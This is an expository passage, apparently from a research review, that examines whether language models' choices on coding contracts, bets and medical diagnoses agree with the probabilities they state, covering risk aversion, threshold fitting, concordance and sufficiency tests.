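The equation for *w* = 1 then gives *u*(2), the equation for *w* = −1 gives *u*(−2), and so on outwards until the whole curve is known.

Every model was risk-averse at every level of wealth, so the models declined some contracts with a positive expected value under their own stated probabilities. For most models, risk aversion was roughly constant when their wealth was −$2 or higher, and lower when they were further in debt. Barkan and colleagues see a weak resemblance to prospect theory, an account of human choice in which people take more risks when they are losing. The evidence for the drop is limited, because even a model that accepted every contract would make fewer than one in ten of its decisions while more than $2 in debt.

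These curves seem unlikely to describe the models' preferences. An agent whose threshold is 70% at every level of wealth would value each extra dollar only three sevenths as much as the one before. If the first dollar it wins adds 1 unit of utility, winning $8 adds about 1.75 and losing $1 subtracts 2.33, so it would turn down a coin flip that pays $8 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Some models might do the same, but nobody offered them such a bet.

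The prompt's wording may be a simpler explanation for the risk aversion. The stated goal is to maximize profit, which calls for accepting any contract with a chance of success above 50%. But the prompt also includes a warning that some contracts are very hard and an instruction to "decline any contract on which you're not confident you can succeed". Few people would call themselves confident at 55%, so a model that declines at that probability may just be following the instruction, and the method would count this as an aversion to losing money. Running the experiment again without that sentence would show how much of the risk aversion remains.

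### Consistent bets that earn nothing

Agreement does not require calibration. If a model's stated probabilities are too high, a threshold on them can predict its decisions perfectly even though the model makes no money.

In *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), an earlier companion post, the same researchers chose which contracts to accept by applying a threshold to the models' stated probabilities, rather than letting the models decide. With equal gains and losses and a 50% success rate, under a risk-neutral threshold, GPT-4.1 took every contract and failed half of them, for a profit of zero. The threshold that best fitted GPT-4.1's actual results would have earned about 10 cents per contract, compared with 50 cents for perfect self-knowledge.

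An overconfident bettor can therefore profit from some caution. If a model's success rate is always 20 points below the probability it states, it maximizes profit by taking only the contracts to which it gives at least a 70% chance of success. Its choices would disagree with its stated probabilities more often than a risk-neutral bettor's would, but it would earn more.

When every contract has the same pair of payoffs, the fitted threshold is ambiguous. A model that states 70% and is indifferent between taking and declining the contract may weigh losses more heavily than gains, or it may treat its own 70% as closer to 50%. A small Kelly stake is ambiguous in the same way.

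Over the nine contracts, Claude Sonnet 3.5's acceptance rate fell much more than its stated probability did. Barkan and colleagues attribute such falls to risk aversion. Suppose a model accepts a contract only if it estimates at least a 75% chance of success, and most of its estimates start between 75% and 85%. If failures lower every estimate by ten points, most of them drop below the threshold, and the model goes from accepting nearly every contract to declining nearly every one. Those estimates are still at least 65%, so a risk-neutral bettor would keep accepting.

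The threshold might also have risen. *Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?*, a workshop version of the paper, says that Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 did better "by increasing their risk aversion", while the later abstract attributes the improvement to reduced overconfidence. The prompt could produce either effect, because it tells the model to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence and to be more judicious. Grouping decisions by wealth doesn't show which effect occurred, since a model with zero profit could be on its first contract or could have won four and lost four. Fitting separate thresholds to the first and last contracts would show whether the threshold rose.

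Newer models still overestimate themselves. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had coding agents attempt 100 difficult software tasks, then asked other agents built on the same models how likely each solution was to be correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, which succeeded on 35% of the tasks, and 77% for Gemini 3 Pro, which succeeded on 22%. Claude Opus 4.5 came closer, with an estimate of 61% and a success rate of 27%. The agents weren't offered bets, but if the GPT agent had bet $1 at even odds on every solution, it would have lost an average of 30 cents per bet, while its estimates implied an average gain of 46 cents.

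### What a score close to 1 is worth

The threshold test gives a high score to any model that nearly always makes the same choice. If a model accepts 95 contracts out of 100, a threshold of zero predicts 95% of its decisions, even if the five refusals are unrelated to its stated probabilities. The score should therefore be read alongside the share of contracts each model accepted. A score near 1 is weak evidence that choices follow stated probabilities when a model accepts almost every contract, and much stronger evidence when it accepts about half.

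The threshold is also hard to estimate for a model that rarely declines. If the model accepts every contract in a group and its lowest stated probability for that group is 85%, any threshold from zero to 85% fits its choices equally well. By the formula above, losing a dollar could then weigh anywhere from zero to 5.7 times as much as winning one.

Barkan and colleagues fitted each threshold to the same decisions they scored it on. This hardly matters in a group of several hundred decisions, where a single threshold can fit little of the noise, but it does in the smallest groups. To be $8 down, a model must accept and fail eight contracts in a row, and only two of the 512 sequences begin with eight unsolvable tasks, so that group contains at most two decisions. A threshold can sort two decisions perfectly unless the model accepted only the contract it thought less likely to succeed, or stated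 the same probability for both and accepted only one. If each level of wealth counts equally in the average, as the description of the method suggests, these small groups raise the score. Fitting the thresholds on half of the sequences and scoring them on the other half would remove this advantage.

A more serious problem is that the model gives its probability and its decision in the same reply. The required format is a single line with the likelihood of success before the decision, so the model has already written "90%", say, when it chooses between yes and no. Earlier lines also stay in the conversation. A model that accepted at 80% and declined at 65% can decide on the next contract by matching those choices, though this alone would not produce the same threshold in separate sequences.

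Models can still choose actions that contradict their stated probabilities when they give both in the same reply. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) asked six small open models for a probability and an action in cases from areas such as medicine and finance. The models had to choose between acting and holding back, given a penalty for each kind of mistake. When they answered without reasoning first, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability they gave.

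Part of the difference comes from the scoring. Yamin and colleagues used the true break-even probability, so they would count a cautious threshold as a source of errors, while Barkan and colleagues would fit the threshold to the model's choices. Yamin and colleagues also gave models harder decisions. One type of mistake could carry ten times the penalty of the other, so the break-even probability ranged from 9% to 91%, and the models had to work it out from descriptions of insurance, trading and other situations. A contract that pays or costs $1 needs no such calculation. The models in the contract experiment were also mostly larger.

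Yamin and colleagues also asked for the probability in a separate conversation that did not mention actions or payoffs. Adding the payoffs moved the small models' stated probabilities by roughly 16 to 24 percentage points when they answered directly, after allowing for random variation. If payoffs have any similar effect on larger models, a contractor model may state a different probability with a dollar at risk than it would if a user only asked whether it could do the task.

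*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides better evidence that the link is not just copying. Kumaran had models answer a question and rate their confidence before telling them that a decision would follow. He later showed each model its answer again and had it choose whether to give that answer to a user or say "I don't know". Confidence predicted this choice substantially better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In two open models, Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the internal state just after answering already contained information about the later decision.

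These results fit Barkan and colleagues' finding that models' choices follow their stated confidence even though that confidence predicts success poorly. They also suggest a different interpretation of that finding. After Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that tracked the evidence for the answer, the remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by the answer, but was almost useless for predicting whether the answer was correct. "85% likely to succeed" may therefore partly express the model's willingness to go ahead, which would help explain why it then does so. In that case, the model's choices would still agree with the number it states, but the number would be only partly an estimate of its chance of success. The choices in Kumaran's study had no payoffs, though, so they can't show whether a model uses the right confidence threshold for going ahead.

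Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, found a similar regularity in drone navigation, medical triage and investment. Models rated how risky a situation was, then chose one of several actions. When it rated situations as similarly risky, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its most common option 99.7% of the time on average. Grok 4, the least consistent of the six models, did so 80.3% of the time. This measure shares a weakness with the threshold test, because a model that always chose the same option would score 100%.

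A rational threshold for accepting a contract moves when the payoffs change. The contracts always paid or cost $1, so the test could not distinguish a model that weighed the gain against the loss from one that had learned to accept whenever its probability was above 70%. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the loss. Models could answer a question or abstain, with 1 point for a correct answer and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong one. A penalty of 1 gives the same odds as the contracts, while the break-even probability is 91% at a penalty of 10 and 99% at 100.

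The models hardly reacted and went on answering almost everything. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very hard questions, GPT-5-mini's average stated confidence was 67% when the penalty was 10 or more, so it should usually have abstained. Only about 26% of its decisions were the right ones given its stated confidence. Explicitly telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. This doesn't prove that the contractor models would have ignored a $10 penalty, because models' strong habit of answering questions may be harder to override than any habit of accepting contracts. But the contractor models' near-perfect scores at one pair of payoffs give no reason to expect that they would have responded to it.

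## Bets at four payoffs on patients, games and social-science experiments

The coding contracts always paid or cost one dollar, and each model wrote its probability just before its decision. Smolin and Wilder, who wrote the prompts about the 70-year-old man and kidney disease, instead offered bets at four payoffs and asked for the probability in a separate prompt that didn't mention a bet. Both prompts gave the models the same evidence about the case, whereas Pal and colleagues' models saw a market price only when they bet. This makes the experiment the most direct comparison of stated probabilities with accepted and declined bets. The strongest models' bets closely matched their stated probabilities. Weaker models were more willing to bet when they had given a higher probability, but they often needed a higher probability than the odds required before they would accept.

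### Sixteen questions about each case

The nine models are Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google; two larger Gemma models; Llama 3.1 70B; Qwen3 32B; DeepSeek V3.2; GLM-5; and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra was the strongest of the nine. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists it as the middle of three tiers in its generation, below the flagship, Sol.

Each model answered questions about 500 cases in each of three domains. The kidney cases are patient profiles from a US national health survey. The second domain is Werewolf, a game in which players with secret roles try to work out who is a werewolf. Smolin and Wilder took transcripts of games between language models, stopped each one at some turn, and asked about one player from the viewpoint of another who is not a werewolf. In the third domain, social-science survey experiments, the model reads the materials for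 two conditions and judges whether Condition A produced a higher average response than Condition B. In one experiment, participants read an article about either rising share prices or mobile phone networks, then rated how blue-collar workers had fared over the past year.

The model answered sixteen prompts about each case, writing out its reasoning before each answer. In one, it gave a probability between 0 and 1. In two others, it gave a coarser estimate, once on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" and once by choosing among five ranges. In another, it made a decision that involved no numbers, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining twelve prompts presented four decision problems, each worded three ways.

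| Bet wording | Threshold wording | Error-cost wording | Where a risk-neutral model switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 2 or lose 1 | Act if the probability is at least 33.3% | A miss costs 2 times a false alarm | 33.3% |
| Gain 4 or lose 1 | At least 20% | 4 times | 20% |
| Gain 9 or lose 1 | At least 10% | 9 times | 10% |
| Gain 19 or lose 1 | At least 5% | 19 times | 5% |

In the kidney version of the error-cost wording, a miss means failing to screen a patient who has the disease, and a false alarm means screening one who does not. If a miss is *r* times as bad as a false alarm, screening has the lower expected loss when *pr* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/(1 + *r*). The threshold 1/(1 + *r*) is also the break-even probability of a bet that gains *r* and loses 1. A risk-neutral model that gives a patient a 15% chance of having the disease should therefore decline the bets that gain 2 or 4, accept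 the ones that gain 9 or 19, and make the matching choices in the other two wordings.

### One hidden number for each case

Counting the bets that contradict the stated probability would give trivial mismatches as much weight as serious ones, the same problem as with Pal and colleagues' market bets. In one Werewolf prompt, for example, two of the six suspects are werewolves and nothing yet distinguishes the suspects, so a sensible estimate is one third, exactly the break-even probability of the bet that gains 2.

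Stated probabilities also vary from one reply to the next, partly because the model writes new reasoning each time. (In a side experiment with two of the models, differences in the reasoning text explained about half of the variation in their repeated estimates for a case.)

Smolin and Wilder therefore treat all sixteen answers as noisy readings of one hidden number, *z*, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief about the case. Examiners similarly treat the answers on a test as noisy signs of one underlying ability.

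Smolin and Wilder set the scale of *z* by assuming that the probability a model states equals *z* on average. A hidden belief of 22% therefore means that the model would state 22% on average if it answered the same case many times.

Each yes-or-no decision then gets its own curve. If *P* is the probability that the model says yes, the curve is

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)), with *b* > 0.

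This is a logit curve, named after the logarithm of the odds, or logit. The slope *b* determines how sharply the model moves from no to yes as *z* rises, and the intercept *a* shifts the curve left or right. The decision threshold is the midpoint of the curve, where yes and no are equally likely. There the left-hand side is zero, so the odds *z*/(1 − *z*) equal *e* to the power −*a*/*b*.

Suppose a model's curve for the bet that gains 4 and loses 1 has an intercept of 2.2 and a slope of 2. The odds at the midpoint are then *e* to the power −1.1, or about 0.33, so the decision threshold is near 25%. A risk-neutral bettor would switch at 20%. The table shows how often this model would accept the bet, and how often a model with the same threshold but a slope four times as steep would.

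| Hidden belief | Choice of a risk-neutral bettor | Accepts with slope 2 | Accepts with slope 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Decline | 10% | Under 0.1% |
| 20% | Indifferent | 36% | 9% |
| 22% | Accept | 42% | 21% |
| 25% | Accept | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | Accept | 80% | 99.6% |

When a model's belief is 22%, the bet has an expected gain of 0.1 points, but the model with the shallower curve declines it 58% of the time and the one with the steeper curve 79% of the time. Both models are more cautious than a risk-neutral bettor by the same amount, but the choices of the model with the steeper curve are easier to predict.

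The last assumption is that once we know *z*, none of the sixteen answers helps to predict the others. A general reluctance to bet is compatible with this, because it shifts the curves for the bets and shows up as a higher decision threshold. But a reluctance that varied between patients for reasons unrelated to their risk would violate the assumption, because it would make the four bets on a patient rise and fall together in a way that a single number could not explain. Smolin and Wilder also tried using two hidden numbers per case and, separately, more flexible curves. Neither version predicted the models' answers noticeably better.

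The curves must be restricted because a single number with enough decimal places could otherwise encode any sixteen answers. In a separate essay, *Do LLMs have beliefs?*, Wilder argues more generally that any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre set of beliefs and preferences, so attributing beliefs is only useful if we also specify how they should affect behaviour. Here the main requirement is that a higher *z* makes the model more likely to say yes.

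Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on about two thirds of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they estimated *z* from the three probability answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, then estimated *z* from the decisions and predicted the probability answers. They also tested whether decisions carry no information about the outcome beyond what the belief contains, a condition from *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026). They found only small violations in capable models.

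### Ordering cases and switching at the right number

Smolin and Wilder's main measure of success is concordance, the share of patient pairs that a prediction orders correctly. Each pair has one patient on whom the model accepted a bet and one on whom it declined. The prediction orders the pair correctly if it gives the first patient the higher chance of acceptance. Ties get half credit. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect ordering scores 1.

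The most capable models had concordance between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains. Weaker models scored much lower. Their chance of saying yes still rose with the inferred belief, but gradually and noisily, while the strong models came closer to switching abruptly at a threshold.

Bets can have high concordance with the stated probabilities and still disagree with them at the offered odds. For example, three hypothetical models all state probabilities of 8%, 15%, 22%, 30% and 45% for five patients. Each model can accept or decline a bet on each patient that gains 4 or loses 1, so the break-even probability is 20%.

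| Model | Accepts the bet at | Concordance | Choices that agree with the stated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 22%, 30%, 45% | 1 | 5 of 5 |
| Cautious | 45% | 1 | 3 of 5 |
| Erratic | 15%, 22%, 45% | 0.67 | 3 of 5 |

The cautious model has perfect rank agreement, meaning that whenever it accepts one bet and declines another, it has stated a higher probability for the one it accepts. It lacks numerical agreement because it starts accepting bets somewhere between 30% and 45%, although the break-even probability is 20%. Counting mismatches would not distinguish it from the erratic model, but the two need different remedies. If we knew the cautious model's threshold, we could predict all its bets from its stated probabilities, but no threshold would predict all of the erratic model's bets.

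*The C-index illusion* (2026) makes the same criticism of concordance in medicine, where researchers use it to judge predictions of how long patients will survive. Concordance depends only on the order of the predictions, so if the risk-neutral model in the table halved every probability it stated but bet as before, its concordance would still be 1. But it would then accept bets at stated probabilities of 11% and 15%, and both choices would contradict the odds.

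Smolin and Wilder also report *R*², the share of the variation in answers that their predictions explain, which was 60–90% for the most capable models. Unlike concordance, *R*² falls if a prediction puts the switch in the wrong place. But in the main analysis they fit a separate curve to each prompt, so if a model accepts a 4-to-1 bet only above 50%, the curve for that bet will have its midpoint at 50% and will still predict the answers well. Barkan and colleagues' fitted thresholds for the coding contracts had the same limitation.

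Their result on how much can be predicted from one stated probability is also mostly about order. They compared predictions from that number alone with predictions from all of a model's other answers about the case, measuring each by how far its concordance exceeds 0.5. For example, if the single number gives a concordance of 0.88 and the other answers together give 0.92, the single number recovers 0.38/0.42, or about 90%, of the predictive performance. The figure was above 90% for the best models and considerably lower for weak ones.

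So a user can learn nearly as much about which cases one of the best models would rather bet on by asking it for a probability as by asking it fifteen other questions. To know whether the model will take a particular bet, the user also needs to know the point at which it switches from declining bets to accepting them.

### Where the models switch

Because the stated probability fixes the scale of *z*, Smolin and Wilder can compare each curve's midpoint, the decision threshold, with the value implied by the prompt. They plot the results for Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.6 Terra. Terra, the strongest of the three, had the thresholds closest to the implied values.

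The weaker models' thresholds also depended on the wording. These models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another wording. The strongest models showed little of this effect.

A model that states 60% but refuses 2-to-1 odds may have a betting threshold above 60%. In Smolin and Wilder's view, such a model doesn't necessarily decide by working out the probability it would state and comparing it with the odds.

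Another of their tests comes closer to measuring numerical agreement. They replaced the separate curves with a shared one,

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *a* + *b* × [ln(*z*/(1 − *z*)) − ln(*t*/(1 − *t*))],

where *t* is the threshold that the prompt implies and *a* and *b* are the same for every wording. They fitted the shared curve on two of the wordings and used it to predict choices in the one they had left out. When the bets are left out, the curve has no chance to learn that a model is unusually cautious about betting, so such caution would make the predictions worse. For the most capable models, the predictions remained accurate, with *R*² of roughly 0.6 to 0.8, even when the test cases came from a domain that the researchers had also left out. For weaker models, the predictions were significantly less accurate than those from separate curves.

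The shared curve can still miss an error that affects every wording equally, which only the threshold estimates would reveal. With *a* = −1 and *b* = 2, for instance, a model would switch at 29% instead of the 20% the prompt implies, whether the prompt describes a bet, a threshold or the costs of mistakes.

Yamin and colleagues provide independent evidence that a new wording can disrupt a model's decisions while barely changing its stated probabilities. They fine-tuned small models to choose actions that fit their own probabilities, using eight wordings that included a bookmaker's bet, an insurance policy and a choice between a flat fee and a contingent one. They then tested the models on wordings left out of training. When the models answered without reasoning, an unfamiliar wording increased the shift in their stated probabilities by at most two percentage points. But if the models had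 trained on nothing similar to that wording, 16% to 43% of their decisions contradicted their stated probabilities.

### Why a bet might require a higher probability

The four payoffs that Smolin and Wilder used could help test whether risk aversion explains the higher thresholds for bets, because different causes would produce different sets of thresholds. If a model counts every point lost as two points, it should accept a bet that gains *g* or loses 1 when *pg* > 2(1 − *p*), or *p* > 2/(2 + *g*). A model that ignores the payoffs and bets only on events it considers more likely than not would have a threshold of 1/2 at all four payoffs.

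| Gain, for a loss of 1 | Risk-neutral threshold | Threshold if losses count double | Threshold if the model backs the likelier outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 33.3% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 18.2% | 50% |
| 19 | 5% | 9.5% | 50% |

The two models have the same threshold at 2-to-1 odds, but their thresholds are 40 points apart at 19-to-1. A threshold that hardly changes as the gain increases would suggest that a model is insensitive to the odds, which is a different problem from loss aversion. Smolin and Wilder report that thresholds were often higher for bets, but they do not test which pattern the increases follow.

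Offering bets on events with known probabilities would also help, because a refusal would then not be evidence about the model's beliefs. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, ran an experiment of this kind for the research organisation Rethink Priorities. The model chooses between a 50% chance of winning 20 tokens and a guaranteed amount, which the researchers vary from 5 to 15 tokens. The tokens have no value outside the game. The researchers estimate the guaranteed amount at which the model switches from gambling to taking the tokens. Because the amounts increase in whole tokens, the estimate for a risk-neutral model is about 9.5.

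GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49. This fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that the betting effect is largely absent in the strongest models, which they say include a GPT-5.6 model. But weaker models are not always risk-averse. In a version of the experiment with dollars, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick stayed within 4% of risk neutrality at every stake from $10 to $10 million. Smolin and Wilder did not test either model, but the result is a reason to doubt that risk aversion alone explains why weaker models treat bets differently.

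Not all of the newest models are risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 was markedly more cautious than other leading models, especially in realistic scenarios such as choosing a pension fund's investments. Smolin and Wilder did not test Claude models, so their result for the strongest models may not apply to every developer's models.

The models may also have been cautious on behalf of an imagined user, since the bet prompt asks whether the model would *recommend* accepting, while the screening prompts ask it to decide. Mikaelson and colleagues found that who receives the tokens made a difference for five of nine models. All five were at least as cautious on behalf of a person as for any other recipient. The largest difference was for Kimi K3, which switched at 9.60 tokens when playing for itself and 7.76 when playing for a person. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 in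 both cases. Asking "do you accept this bet?" instead would show how much, if at all, the word "recommend" raised the thresholds in Smolin and Wilder's experiment.

The points also have no stated value, so a model has little reason to avoid losing them. When Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their tokens would determine things such as a person's money or an AI system's computing resources, most became more cautious in at least some conditions. Bets in points might therefore understate how much a model's actions would depart from its stated probabilities if the outcome mattered. This evidence is indirect because Mikaelson and colleagues' gambles were all at even chances, while Smolin and Wilder's were on uncertain events at longer odds.

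Wording can also affect choices. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, described the same risky choices either by what would be saved or by what would be lost. The six models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose the safe option 27 to 79 percentage points less often under the loss wording. A model with a fixed attitude to risk would have chosen it equally often under both. Smolin and Wilder's bets mention gains and losses, while their threshold prompts mention neither, so a similar effect could explain part of the gap between the two sets of answers.

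### Only long odds

Every bet in the experiment has a break-even probability of 33.3% or lower. A model that states a higher probability should accept all four bets, so its choices can reveal too much caution but not too much boldness. For example, a model that states 40% should decline a bet that gains 1 or loses 4, which breaks even at 80%, but the experiment included no such bet. The bets also can't distinguish a model that acts on a stated 60% from one that acts as if it were certain.

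This matters less for the patients than for the games and experiments. In the test cases, about 18% of the patients had kidney disease, so many of the probabilities stated for them probably fell within the range that the bets cover. But 48% of the Werewolf players in question were werewolves, and Condition A had the higher average in 39% of the experiments, so a reasonably accurate model would often state probabilities above a third in those two domains. Yamin and colleagues' decisions, with break-even probabilities up to 91%, also cover the upper range, but only for small models.

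The long odds also make some questions strange. Under one threshold prompt in the social-science domain, the model should prioritize Condition A if there is at least a 5% chance that A produces the higher average. A model that gives A a 10% chance must then choose A, even though it rates A as less likely to produce the higher average. A weak model might choose the other condition because the instruction seems perverse, and the analysis would record this as a high threshold.

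### Noisy models and missing cases

The threshold estimates are least reliable for the models that seem to have the worst thresholds. A weak model's choices depend only loosely on its inferred belief, which gives its curve a shallow slope. Because the threshold depends on the intercept divided by the slope, a small change in such a model's behaviour can shift the threshold a lot. With a slope of 0.3 and an intercept of 1, the threshold is about 3%. If the intercept falls to 0.5, the threshold rises to 16%, although the model's chance of accepting a bet at a belief of 20% drops only from 64% to 52%. Describing such a model's choices as noisy is more informative than reporting a particular threshold.

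Smolin and Wilder also dropped any case where their program failed to read one or more of a model's sixteen answers. GPT-5.6 Terra lost no cases. Llama 3.1 70B lost 37% of its Werewolf cases and 20% of its social-science cases, and Gemma 3 4B lost 19% of its Werewolf cases. A small share of unreadable replies may explain these losses. If 97.2% of replies are readable and failures are independent, all sixteen will be readable in about 63% of cases (0.972^16), which is the share of Werewolf cases Llama kept.

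If the formatting errors are random, they do little harm beyond leaving Llama with only about 60 Werewolf cases for testing. But they may cluster in long or confusing transcripts, where a weak model's answers are probably also the least consistent. Dropping those cases would then make Llama look more coherent than it is and understate the gap between it and the strongest models.

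## Diagnoses tested without assuming what the model wants

Smolin and Wilder's weaker models often needed a higher probability than the odds required before they would bet. Their stated probabilities may have had little to do with their bets, or the models may simply have disliked losing points. Choices at known odds can't settle this, because some set of preferences will excuse almost any refusal. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised two tests that assume no particular preferences. They found that models' choices contained information that their stated probabilities left out, although for most models the amount was fairly small. (Khurram Yamin also led the study that trained small models to act on their own probabilities. The paper discussed here had an earlier title, *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*)

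### A diagnosis is a bet with unstated payoffs

This study used diagnoses instead of bets. A model read about a patient and then diagnosed a condition, ruled it out, or deferred (declined to decide).

A diagnosis has the same structure as a bet, as do the screening decisions in Smolin and Wilder's experiment. A positive diagnosis avoids a missed illness if the patient is ill and causes a false alarm if the patient is well. If a missed illness is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the break-even probability is 10%, as it is for a bet that gains 9 or loses 1.

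Deferring works like declining a bet, except that it may carry a penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.4 for deferring. The choice with the lowest expected penalty is then a negative diagnosis when the probability of illness is below 10%, deferral when it is between 10% and 60%, and a positive diagnosis when it is above 60%.

In the training study, Yamin and colleagues stated in the prompt how bad each kind of error was, so any given probability made one action correct. The diagnosis prompts here do not. A model that gives a patient a 15% chance of being ill and still makes a positive diagnosis could be irrational, or it could be weighting a missed illness nine times as heavily as a false alarm. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) shows that in emergency triage, the same predictions can support very different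 recommendations when these weights change.

Asking the models about their preferences doesn't solve the problem. In a follow-up with the same tasks and models, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) had each model report the relative costs it would use. Combined with the model's stated probabilities, these costs correctly predicted between 24% and 58% of its choices, depending on the model. Costs that the researchers fitted to the choices predicted 61% to 82%, though the fitting gives them an advantage.

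### Sufficiency

The sufficiency test checks whether a model's choice helps predict the true outcome once we know the probability the model stated. If it does, the model used information that it left out of its stated probability.

In an invented example, a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, and 60 of them (30%) have it. The last column shows what we would expect if the model made the same number of positive diagnoses but based them only on the 30% estimate.

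| Choice | Ill patients | Well patients | Share who are ill | Expected ill and well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive diagnosis | 45 | 35 | 56% | 24 and 56 |
| Any other choice | 15 | 105 | 12.5% | 36 and 84 |

The model diagnosed 75% of the ill patients and 25% of the well ones. A rational agent that sincerely gave every patient a 30% chance of illness would not produce this pattern, because all 200 patients would present it with the same gamble. It might diagnose everyone to avoid missing an illness, or no one to avoid false alarms. If it had no clear preference, it might choose at random, but it would then diagnose about the same share of ill and well patients. To diagnose the ill patients more often, it would have to use information that distinguishes them from the well ones, and its probability for those patients should then be higher than 30%.

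Formally, let *θ* be the patient's true condition, *a* the model's action and *p* its stated probability. Sufficiency requires

Pr(*a* | *p*, *θ*) = Pr(*a* | *p*).

Yamin and colleagues prove that this holds for a broad class of nearly rational agents. Let *u*(*a*, 1) be the value the agent places on action *a* if the patient is ill and *u*(*a*, 0) its value if the patient is well. The expected value of the action is

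*v*ₐ(*p*) = *p* *u*(*a*, 1) + (1 − *p*) *u*(*a*, 0).

The agent chooses each action with some probability *q*ₐ, and it picks these probabilities to maximize

Σ *q*ₐ*v*ₐ(*p*) − *C*(*q*),

where *C* is a convex function that lets the agent sometimes take an action other than the best one. Different versions of *C* describe agents that make random errors, agents whose tastes vary from moment to moment, and agents that prefer to stay close to a default policy. For all of them, the patient's details affect the choice only through *p*. Once *p* is fixed, so are the chances of each action, and the action can't give any further information about *θ*. The same argument covers people who weigh losses more heavily than gains. It also covers the log-utility bettor who sincerely believes 60% but refuses a large bet at even odds.

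The sufficiency test requires the outcomes but not the payoffs, the reverse of testing agreement at known odds. It does not test calibration. If 100 of the 200 patients were ill, the stated 30% would be badly wrong, but the model would still pass as long as it diagnosed the illness in the same share of ill and well patients.

The argument assumes that a mistake is equally bad for every patient. Suppose a model sincerely gives old and young patients the same 30% but considers a missed illness worse in the old. It will diagnose more of the old patients. If the old are ill more often than the model realizes, the patients it diagnoses will tend to be ill more often than those it doesn't, and it will fail the test even though it reported its probabilities sincerely. Yamin and colleagues deliberately exclude such preferences. If the seriousness of a mistake could vary freely between patients, it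 could explain any set of choices, so no choices could fail the test.

### Monotonicity

A model could pass the sufficiency test even if its stated probabilities had no effect on its choices, for example by stating random numbers and diagnosing at random. The monotonicity test therefore checks whether, as the model's stated probability of illness rises, its choices shift towards actions that are better when the patient is ill.

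With only two actions, this is easy to check. Suppose a model diagnoses half of the patients to whom it gives a 30% chance, a fifth of those at 60% and nearly all of those at 90%. No fixed weighting of missed and wrong diagnoses could explain the lower rate at 60%.

Deferral complicates the test because a model may defer either more or less as its probability of illness rises. Yamin and colleagues therefore give each action a value *d*ₐ = *u*(*a*, 1) − *u*(*a*, 0), which is how much better the action turns out if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. With the costs of 1, 4 and 0.4 from the earlier example, *d* is 1 for a positive diagnosis, 0 for deferral and −4 for a negative diagnosis. The average of *d* over the model's choices should never fall as *p* rises.

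The proof is short. Let *q* be the agent's choice probabilities at *p*, and *q*′ its choice probabilities at a higher probability *p*′. Each must be at least as good as the other at its own probability:

*q* · *v*(*p*) − *C*(*q*) ≥ *q*′ · *v*(*p*) − *C*(*q*′)

*q*′ · *v*(*p*′) − *C*(*q*′) ≥ *q* · *v*(*p*′) − *C*(*q*)

Adding these cancels the *C* terms and leaves (*q*′ − *q*) · (*v*(*p*′) − *v*(*p*)) ≥ 0. Since *v*(*p*′) − *v*(*p*) = (*p*′ − *p*)*d*, we get *q*′ · *d* ≥ *q* · *d*.

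The researchers don't know *d*, so they infer it from the model's choices. They sort the model's stated probabilities into five groups, from lowest to highest, and calculate how often the model took each action in each group. They then search for values of *d* between 0 and 1 that make the average *d* rise as steadily as possible from group to group, and report the smallest step between neighbouring groups whose choices differ. A positive result means that the average rises at every such step (strict monotonicity), while a negative result means that no values of *d* can prevent a fall.

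Because the search allows any ordering of the actions, the test can't detect a model whose diagnoses run opposite to its stated probabilities. A model that made fewer positive diagnoses as its stated probability rose would pass, because its choices would fit an agent that prefers to be wrong.

### What the models did

Two of the four medical tasks, heart disease in hospital patients and diabetes in respondents to a US telephone survey, use real records. The other two, fever in children and colic in crying infants, draw cases from probabilistic models that a pediatrics specialist built. Yamin and colleagues tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5, running GPT-5 at both minimal and high reasoning effort. Each of these four model settings answered questions about 200 cases per task, with five repetitions, and gave its probabilities and diagnoses in separate contexts.

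In the follow-up, Yamin and colleagues also tried including in the diagnosis prompt the probability a model had stated in a separate context. Costs fitted to the new choices then predicted 85% to 100% of them, so the models acted much more consistently when the prompt included the probability.

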